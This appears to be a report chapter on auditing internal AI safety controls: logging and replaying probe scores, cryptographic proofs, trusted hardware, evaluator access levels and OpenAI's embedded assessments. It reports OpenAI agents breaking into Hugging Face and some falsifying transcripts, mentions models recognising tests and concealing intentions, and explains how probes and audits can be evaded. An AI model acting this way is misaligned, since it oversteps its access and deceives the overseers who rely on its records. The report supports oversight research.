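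The same trade-off applies to the chain of thought. Process supervision, which gives feedback on a model's reasoning steps as well as its final answer, might make models safer but may require training the chain of thought. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that process supervision may turn out to be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. That seems sensible, since it isn't obvious that being able to monitor bad behaviour is better than reducing it. But a developer who trains the chain of thought in this way should stop citing it as independent evidence that the training worked.

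Preserving monitorability can also take more computing power. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a developer can sometimes replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Looped transformers offer savings but make less of the reasoning readable, so a developer who prioritizes readable reasoning may have to pay more for the same performance than a competitor who does not.

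## Recording internal signals and proving the record is true

A probe reading such as 2.6 disappears when the model moves on to the next token, unless the developer stores it or can compute it again. For a model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers in each activation and 2 bytes for each number, storing the activations from every layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token, or about 1.3 TB for a million tokens. Storing only one 4-byte score per token takes 4 MB for the same million tokens.

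| What the developer keeps | Size per million tokens | What a reviewer can do with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation | 1.3 TB | Apply any new probe at any layer |
| Activations at three layers | 49 GB | Apply new probes at those layers |
| One score per token | 4 MB | See what one probe reported |
| The tokens, for replay on demand | About 4 MB, plus the settings | Regenerate everything else, if the replay is accurate |

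A service that handles a billion tokens a day would need 1.3 petabytes of new storage daily to keep every activation, so full capture only makes sense for short investigations. Storing only the scores takes almost no space, but if researchers later find a better direction for deception, they can't apply it to the old scores.

Replay takes about as little space as storing scores and can regenerate far more, but the developer also has to keep every old version of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, as much as the activations for about 107,000 tokens. Most developers would probably do best to store all the scores and tokens and, around each alarm, the full activations at a few layers.

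### What a replay needs

To replay a conversation, an auditor feeds the recorded text back into the same model and reads the activations again. This is usually faster than the original run, because the model can process the whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a study of how to check an AI provider's work, put the usual gain at three to five times. The auditor needs:

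- **The exact weights** of the model that ran, including any later fine-tuning.
- **The exact prompt**, including hidden instructions and the results of tools.
- **The tokens the model wrote.** Asking it to write them again may give a different answer.
- **The control's settings.** If steering was on at layer 15, it changed the activations from there onwards, so the replay has to apply the same push at the same tokens.
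- **Similar hardware and software**, or a measured allowance for the differences.

The last item matters because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a real model, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

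Supplying the recorded tokens stops small differences from growing into a different text, but the activations still vary slightly. If the alarm threshold is 2, a replay score of 2.58 instead of 2.6 makes no difference. But a token that originally scored 2.01 could score 1.99 in the replay, which would suggest that the alarm should not have sounded. The auditor and developer therefore need to agree on a tolerance in advance, based on honest reruns.

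Choosing the tolerance can be difficult. Karvonen and colleagues found that one legitimate way of running a Qwen model differed from the others about as much as a version with deliberately reduced precision did. A tolerance wide enough to accept that legitimate method would also have accepted the reduced-precision version.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, are even harder to replay. The choice of subnetworks can depend on the other requests the server was handling at the time, so an exact replay might need other users' conversations.

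### When the prompt is not the original

A reconstructed prompt can contain information the model never saw. In the study of tool-using agents described earlier, Sinha labelled every activation by whether its prompt was the exact text the model had received or a reconstruction from stored fields. Early versions of the recording prompts included the tool call the agent was about to make and whether the case contained an attack. A monitor could then predict an unsafe call by detecting the answer in its input, which inflated the results. The mistake showed up in records of how each run was set up, and Sinha removed the extra information.

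After the correction, Sinha's probe separated attacked cases from clean ones almost perfectly with both exact prompts (AUROC 1.000) and reconstructed ones (AUROC 0.999). Reconstructed prompts can therefore be good enough, although a difference would be hard to detect on a task this easy.

Omitting or restoring text can mislead an auditor. For example, once an agent has replaced its earlier work with a summary, replaying the full conversation would produce activations for text that was no longer in the model's input. An auditor can guard against this by asking for a hash of the exact tokens the model received. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from data, and even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different string.

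### A minimum log entry

The table shows the least that a log entry for a detector should contain, using the running example.

| Field | Example | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Time and entry number | 14:03:22 UTC, entry 48,112 | When the control ran, and whether entries are missing |
| Model version | Hash of the weights | Which model to replay |
| Control version | Hash of the vector and its code | Which probe and pooling method ran |
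| Input and position | Hash of the exact tokens; token 412 | Whether a replay uses the right text |
| Layer | 20 | Where to read the activation |
| Threshold | 2 | Whether the score should have raised an alarm |
| Score | 2.6 | Whether a replay gives the same reading |
| Action taken | Sent to the AI reviewer | Whether anything responded |

For a steering control, the threshold field would also hold the steering strength, and the score would be the projection just before steering. Most of the fields rarely change during a run, so the developer can store them once at the start and again after any change. The record then grows by about 4 bytes per token.

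The log should include low scores as well as alarms, because a log that records only alarms would be empty whether the detector was running and raised none or was switched off.

Two systems from autumn 2026 show how to tie the fields together. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running AI agents under regulation, signs a record of each model call and each decision to allow or block an action. It also signs the policy together with the prompt and regulations behind it, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later. Developers should protect thresholds in the same way. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs a monitor's verdict together with the exact output it judged, so a developer can't attach a favourable verdict to a different output.

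### Fixing the record with a commitment

The developer writes the log, so outsiders need assurance that nobody rewrote it after an incident. A commitment provides this, and the simplest kind is a hash of the whole log that the developer gives to someone else. If the developer later changes an entry, the log no longer matches the hash.

A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one log entry without seeing all the others, which a single hash of the whole log would not allow. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, does the same for C and D, and combines the two results into a final hash, called the root. To prove that C was in the log, the developer reveals C along with the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the one lodged earlier. For a log with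 a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Developers can also commit to activations. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate tree and let the checker ask about only the layers that matter most for the output. They report that for LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and checking took 0.12% as long as running the model. This overhead is low enough for everyday use. However, the commitment only binds the provider to the activations it reported, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't establish where those activations came from.

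Timing is especially important for probes. A probe doesn't affect what the model writes, so a developer who forgot to run one in July could run it over the saved conversations in August and get almost the same scores. Nobody could tell that log from a genuine one by replay. A commitment lodged with someone else in July would show that the scores existed by then, but not that they were connected to an alarm.

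#### Checking the log against the model

Steering affects the text, so a replay may show whether steering was on. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, using numbers that software generates from a starting value called a seed. Karvonen and colleagues give the checker the same seed, have it work out which token it would have chosen at each point, and measure how far the provider's token falls short of that choice. In honest runs, more than 98% of the provider's tokens match the checker's exactly. The method needed no more than 300 tokens to reliably detect that weights had been rounded to 4 bits.

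It could probably also detect omitted steering, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test this. Steering that activates only on rare harmful requests would leave no trace in ordinary conversations.

They also propose storing a few random projections of each activation as a fingerprint. In the two-number example, (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) both have a projection of 2.6 onto v, but their projections onto a second direction, (0.8, −0.6), are 1.8 and −0.7, so storing both projections distinguishes them. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, fingerprints detected 4-bit rounding from as few as two tokens. An earlier method, TOPLOC, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens according to *VeriLLM* (2025), which is about 8 MB per million tokens. The new fingerprints matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

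A matching fingerprint shows that the model would produce these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could get the text elsewhere and run it through the right model afterwards. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes the same objection to such methods. The checker also needs the weights, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

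### How many records to recheck

An auditor who can rerun the model, perhaps on the developer's premises, can recheck a random sample of log entries instead of all of them. Suppose a log has 100,000 entries, 300 of them are false, and the auditor picks 1% at random. Each false entry has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 300 are left out is about 4.9%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

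With 30 false entries, the probability falls to 26%, and with only one it is 1%. Spot checks can expose widespread falsification, but they usually miss a single altered entry, which might be the one that matters after an incident. An auditor should therefore recheck all the entries around the incident and use random checks for the rest.

The 95% also holds only if rechecking always exposes a false entry. If the tolerance for rounding is so wide that half of the false entries pass, the probability drops to 78%. And the auditor has to choose the sample after the developer has committed to the log, because a developer who knew the sample in advance could make sure that those 1,000 entries were correct.

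### How IMMACULATE audits a model it cannot see

The same arithmetic can work when the auditor has no access to the weights, provided that the developer can prove what a rerun would show. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed such a system to catch providers who save money by serving a cheaper model than they advertise or by charging for tokens they never computed. It works as follows:

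1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model, which commits it to those weights without revealing them.
2. For every request, the server runs its ordinary, lower-precision model. At each choice of a token or an expert subnetwork, it records the scores behind the choice, or just the list of top candidates. It returns the answer with a commitment to these records.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like those of any other user. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof.
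4. The server reruns the request with the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same choices, and measures how far the recorded scores are from the new ones at each step.
5. The server proves that it did this calculation correctly. The auditor receives only the distribution of distances.
6. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

One of the distances is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the server gave two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the rerun gives 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is 0.15. The table shows how often this distance exceeded 0.1, and how often the system detected a single dishonest answer. "8-bit" means the server secretly used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and "smaller model" means it used a model with fewer parameters from the same family.

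| Model | Steps above 0.1: honest | 8-bit | Smaller model | 8-bit answers detected | Smaller-model answers detected | Throughput lost | Time for a proof, relative to an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% | 0.3% | 400 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% | 0.3% | 400 times |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested | 0.9% | 900 times |
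| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | Not tested | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested | 1.0% | 800 times |

An auditor who sends many requests can catch a cheating provider even if each check detects only 1% of dishonest answers. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of at least one detection. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest acting only when at least four of a day's 3,000 audits raise a flag. They estimate that this rule would catch such a cheating provider on at least 30% of days and falsely accuse an honest one on fewer than one day in ten million. The false-accusation rate is an extrapolation, since no honest answer raised a flag in tests on a few thousand requests.

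The proofs are slow, but so few requests need one that the total overhead is negligible. The prototype avoids trusted graphics chips, but it runs the proof step inside a protected area of an Intel processor, so its guarantee still depends on trusting Intel. The abstract, however, describes the system as working without trusted hardware.

#### What it would mean for an internal control

IMMACULATE covers scores for output tokens, token choices and the routing to experts. It doesn't record residual-stream activations or check a probe's reading. A server could switch off every probe and still pass the audit, because the probes don't affect the output.

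A developer could extend the design to cover a steering vector by treating it as part of the published model. A server that left the steering off would then look like one running a different model, at least on requests where the steering changed the answer. To cover a probe, the server would have to commit to each score and include the probe's formula in the proven calculation. Guo and colleagues tested neither extension.

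The guarantee's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. It assumes that the provider wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests, but a developer hiding a safety failure might falsify only the records of one training run. It also assumes that the auditor can pass as an ordinary user, which is impossible for training runs and for agents that only employees use. In those cases, the auditor has to be able to check the record itself.

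### Proofs that anyone can check

*Sable* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that a computation ran as claimed: trusted hardware, reruns by other parties, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs. Only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check the result at any later time, without the weights and without trusting a person or a chip.

Proofs are slow to produce, however. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds for one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days. Rounding is another obstacle, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. The developer therefore has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and serve that version to users.

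Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the computation needed for a proof by proving only part of each run. They divide the model's computation into chunks, with a boundary after every addition to the residual stream. After the provider commits to the activations at all the boundaries, chunks are drawn at random for it to prove. It must always prove the first and last chunks, because they tie the proof to the prompt and the answer.

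Lim and Yong ran this once on Llama-2-70B, with room for just eight tokens. The provider proved five of the computation's 163 chunks, three of them chosen at random. The run took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent on the slow whole-number version of the model. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. If a single chunk was false, though, the three random draws had only a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of including it. Raising the chance of catching the same fault to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

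The random number used for the draw has to come from outside the provider, after somebody else has recorded the commitment. If the draw depends only on the provider's own commitment, the provider can compute it privately, see whether a false chunk would be caught, and keep changing the commitment slightly until the draw misses it. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2.

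This approach is closer than IMMACULATE to what an internal control needs, because the provider commits to activations. Proving a probe's score at layer 20 would still require proofs of the probe and of every earlier chunk, about 41 of the 163. The whole-number model also differs slightly from the original, so a threshold chosen for the original might not suit it. For the small model TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the most likely token at only 85% of positions.

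Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol, but they report its limits in detail. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a different compromise, in which the provider commits to every activation value. The checker then traces a random path from the output back to the input, testing whether each value follows from the ones before it.

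### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the environment loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of the program's code and signs a statement containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives three checks for the recipient: the signature is valid, the hash matches a version the recipient trusts, and the statement is fresh rather than a copy of an old one.

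In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this to show that a safety filter had run. They put an open-source filter in the protected area, together with code that passes all of an agent's inputs and outputs through the filter. The hardware signs a statement covering the filter's code, the user's message and the reply. The check failed in all 210 attempts in which the researchers changed the filter, the statement or the reply.

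Running in the protected area made responses and filtering 25% to 38% slower, and producing a statement took another tenth of a second. These delays seem acceptable for a chatbot. The rented machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

This set-up would not work for a probe as it stands. The agent and the filter both called language models on other companies' servers, so the protected area showed which service the code had contacted but not what happened there. Proving that a probe ran would require running the model itself on protected hardware. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips, and only certain chips offer this protection.

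*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, rates this kind of proof as "near-term". It found that Google's and Amazon's cloud services offer protected hardware, but not as part of their model services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document nothing of the kind. It estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

### What a valid proof leaves open

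None of these methods shows that the control is effective. The content filter in Jin and colleagues' tests caught only 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of its alarms were false. The hardware would still sign a valid statement for each miss. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter, design an agent to get past it, and then show users the proof as evidence that the agent was safe. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof of execution as proof of safety.

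The same would be true of an internal control. Google could in principle have proved that its simplest averaging probe ran on every prompt, even though that probe missed nearly all the long attacks. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so the signed hash is useful only if someone has examined the code behind it.

An auditor therefore needs both error rates from tests, which show how well a particular version of the control works, and a proof or verified log showing that this version was running. The test report should include the control's hash, which links the test results to the version that ran.

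### Objections about privacy and secrecy

Users may object that a replay log preserves their conversations. Storing activations instead doesn't solve this, because tools such as natural language autoencoders can recover much of what a conversation was about. A developer can limit the harm by keeping only the scores and commitments and deleting the text after a fixed period, unless the law requires keeping it longer. Guo and colleagues' design deletes its records if nobody asks for an audit in time. Nobody can replay a conversation once its text is deleted, so the period has to be long enough for incidents to be discovered.

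A commitment can still reveal an entry that has few possible values. If the entry contains only a score from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this.

Protected hardware could also run the replay and report only whether the scores match, so that the auditor never sees the text. This would let the auditor check the log, but judging whether an alarm was justified would still require reading the text to see what the model was doing.

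Developers worry that audits will expose their weights. Most of the methods here can keep the weights private, but not all guarantee it. Lim and Yong's checker doesn't need the weights, but Lim and Yong don't claim that their proofs hide all information about the weights. An assessor can run the replay on the developer's own machines, so the weights don't have to be sent anywhere.

The most serious objection is that publishing a detector helps people evade it. An attacker with the probe's weights and threshold could test prompts against it in private until one passed. Jin and colleagues' method has this weakness, because users can check a filter only if its code is public. A developer could instead publish only the probe's hash and let an assessor test the probe confidentially. The assessor would publish the error rates with the hash, and anyone could check that the running probe was the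 one tested. The public could not repeat the tests, so the value of the proof would depend on the assessor's competence and independence.

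## What outside reviewers are allowed to see

An outside assessor can test a probe with confidence only if the developer provides the probe, a model to run it on and enough time to use them. Developers of closed models have seldom provided that much access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed published practice and concluded that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access (access to weights and activations) on a closed model. They relied on public information, so a developer may have privately given an evaluator more access.

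### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to work. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts, outputs and chain of thought; checkpoints from training; a version without safety training; a switch for the input and output filters | System prompt, list of safety measures, error rates of the filters | At least 20 working days |
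| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the software picks tokens, the probability of each output token, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, sampling settings, descriptions of the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3, white-box | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, attack prompts used in safety work | More than 20 working days |

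Gradients show how a small change in each number inside the model would affect its output. At AL3 the evaluator can change activations as well as view them, which matters because recording alone can't always distinguish between different mechanisms.

The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help with a weapon. The next table applies them to the five questions of an audit.

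| Audit question | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | The developer's description, and indirect signs in behaviour | Also the filters' scores | Yes, by finding the signal in the activations |
| Does it cause the behaviour? | Only for a filter that the evaluator can switch off | The same, with finer measurement | Yes, by removing, inserting or swapping the signal |
| Does it cover the cases that matter? | Partly, by trying many prompts | Better, with more precise error rates | Better still, with the thresholds and training data |
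| Was it running at the time? | No | No | Not without the developer's operating logs |
| Can the reader trust the record? | No | No | Partly, by replay, if the developer supplies the recorded inputs |

Even AL3 is of limited help with the last two questions. An assessor with a complete copy of the model can find out what a probe does today, but the copy doesn't record whether the probe was running last July. To establish that, the assessor needs the developer's logs, its change history and people who were there.

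AL1 lets an evaluator measure a safeguard's effect by comparing results with and without it. If a service refuses 95% of harmful requests with its filters on and 80% with them off, the filters add 15 percentage points to the refusal rate. For a learned refusal, the evaluator can compare the model with a version that never had safety training. That would show whether the training made a difference, but not which internal signal is responsible.

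Evaluators need far fewer samples when they can see token probabilities, as they can at AL2. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, while one who can see the probabilities can read the 0.001 from a single run.

The label "grey-box" does not reliably indicate what access an auditor will get. Charnock and colleagues include viewing some internal activations in their general description of it, but omit activations from their list for AL2. They also place filter thresholds at two different levels of disclosure. An auditor negotiating access should therefore ask by name for activations, the layers needed, the right to change them, and each threshold.

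It is also unclear whether a probe counts as a filter. The levels refer to input and output classifiers, which usually means separate models that read text. A probe such as Google's or Anthropic's reads the main model's activations instead, so a developer could give an evaluator every text filter and still withhold the probe.

Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies can already provide AL2, and developers have granted parts of it before. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with scores and design details. But outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, a quarter of the 20 working days in the table. That is enough time to try known attacks, but hardly enough to find a direction in an unfamiliar model, check it by intervention and repeat the test on new prompts.

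### The case for going deeper

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They note that a model's behaviour depends on where and how it is deployed, that the developer controls most of those conditions, and that no test can cover every possible output. An evaluator who can inspect the model's internals may find a harmful capability that the test conditions did not bring out.

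They go further and claim that such an inspection works independently of deployment. The experiments in earlier sections don't support that, because activations also depend on the input. For example, a limit on the Assistant Axis that suits English does not suit Swahili. Deeper access gives an evaluator more ways to find a problem, but the evaluator still has to choose which inputs to run.

Many useful techniques require less than full access to the weights. In Tlaie and Farrell's classification, an evaluator with access to individual layers can already use sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, but needs more access to map a whole circuit. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. For an audit of an internal control, this would be nearly as good as having the weights. The auditor could find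 a refusal direction, remove it and count how often the model still refuses, working on the developer's machines.

Critics of compulsory outside evaluation often object that there are too few competent evaluators and too little infrastructure. Tlaie and Farrell accept this but argue that waiting would let weak practices become the norm, and they propose starting with the most capable models and the riskiest uses. As precedents, they cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms with access to source code and relevant data, and the assessment of high-risk medical devices, in which outside assessors often review algorithms and training data. These precedents show that companies can open confidential systems to inspection, but they provide less evidence about whether inspectors will understand what is inside a language model.

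Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a different case, about timing and access to the company more than access to the model. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every deployment, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested. An internal read-out might help with this last problem, but only access to the company helps with the others.

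### Security objections and safeguards

Developers have good reasons to hesitate. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways in which access can leak secrets:

- Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, such as the length of its activations.
- Activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer the model, and in some research attackers recovered internal parameters.
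- Details of a safety filter, or a list of prompts that defeat it, would help an attacker.
- An evaluator who works for several companies may carry what he or she learns from one to another, even without meaning to.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

Most of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues propose are already common in other industries. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run agreed analyses through an interface. It can issue accounts that expire, give each evaluator only the access the task requires, record every file opened and command run, screen staff and use confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs, but judge that these need to become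 more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. All of these safeguards take up the developer's staff time, though a dedicated liaison and a shared standard would reduce the time spent negotiating.

With a restricted interface, the assessor might submit a layer and a direction, and the developer's software would return only the activation's projection onto that direction. In the running example, the activation is (3, 1). If the assessor submits the direction (0.6, 0.8), the software returns 2.6, a value that countless other activations would also give. But if the assessor then submits (0.8, −0.6) and receives 1.8, the two answers together determine (3, 1) exactly. For an activation with 8,192 numbers, 8,192 well-chosen questions would do the same. The developer would therefore have to limit the number of directions per input, which is reasonable when an assessor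 is checking one known probe but would seriously hinder an assessor searching for an unknown signal.

Working on the developer's premises avoids much of this. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but was not yet feasible. By the summer of 2026, however, outsiders were working inside OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

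If the three reviewers had divided the roughly 1,300 transcripts between them and worked ten hours a day for six days, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, though their report said the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

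The investigators had more text than they could read, and they used tools whose error rates nobody had measured on this task. This weakness differs from those caused by restricted access. An internal detector could have helped by directing them to the parts worth reading, if its own errors had been known.

The investigators could not use replay because they could not query the main model. Any internal evidence would have had to come from activations or probe scores that OpenAI had already saved. The findings METR published about forged transcripts and the agents' motives rest on what the agents wrote. To judge whether an agent recognised that it had left the test environment, for example, the investigators had to rely on the agent's own account in a record that some agents had tried to falsify.

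CNA reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in a separate pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but the devices they used had to stay on the premises, and OpenAI had the right to redact the public summary.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a longer arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may receive access depending on the needs of each evaluation, including to model checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring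 systems, documentation and discussions with staff.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff |
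| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and improving alignment | Model internals, through Goodfire's own interpretability platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints to query, transcripts from training and tests, and the monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal only; raw chain of thought; selected tests; past transcripts; safety-case documents |

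#### Who can look inside the models

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose described task is to analyse model internals. If its researchers work with activations from OpenAI's closed models, their access would go beyond any that Charnock and colleagues found in January. But the extent of that access is unclear. Goodfire calls it "deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems", a phrase Mother Jones criticises as vague.

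The assignment also looks more like technical help than an audit. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. None of this makes the technical work less valuable, but a company that helps build or repair a control is badly placed to judge it independently. An audit would need somebody else to repeat the tests.

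The access described for the other three does not include activations, though general terms such as "monitoring systems" could cover a probe's scores and thresholds. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the scores and thresholds are included, Apollo could use them to assess the last claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo will see reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning and rewards. With both, a reviewer could check whether OpenAI had been rewarding a model for concealing its intentions.

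METR's assignment shows how the choice of subject limits what an assessor can learn. It covers one training run, the largest of its kind at OpenAI. If the exemption from probe screening that NDTV Profit reported applies to this run, METR will receive the AI reviewer's records but may have no probe scores to examine. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitors, which would be better suited to testing the probes, but the two organizations have not settled its scope.

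#### Time and control over access

The engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment by its staff starting in early December, with a second intended for early 2027. Both are longer than the week that evaluators of the Claude models had, and Apollo's is several times the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimum.

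OpenAI keeps control over the limits of outside reviewers' access. Transluce can ask for more access during its review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can refuse to give Apollo information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

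Transluce has some protection against misuse of these powers. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and on-site equipment. It can appeal decisions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. It will also publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

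#### What the public will learn

Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects the conclusion. METR and Redwood did not fully have this right in their summer review of the monitoring system.

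Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will receive the full report.

The restriction on internal models is more serious for readers who want to know about monitoring. An unreleased model may be the most capable one in the company, and employees and automated agents may use it for months before the public hears of it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in such a model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. A finding about a released model might give readers a rough idea, but they couldn't tell how well it applied to the unreleased one.

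In a report on an internal control, redaction would most affect the details needed to repeat the work. A developer has an obvious reason to remove the probe's vector, its threshold and the prompts that defeated it, but much less reason to remove the number of attacks in the test, how the assessor chose them or the share that the probe missed. An assessor negotiating publication terms would do well to first secure the right to publish these test details, along with a hash of the version tested.

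### How this compares with "employee-like access"

Anthropic had already pledged to admit embedded evaluators when, on 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed such commitments but warned that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

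The November terms do not meet the promise. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with its host, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, contrasts the terms with the access METR described in October as ideal for experiments on unreleased models. Under that ideal, reviewers would have access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

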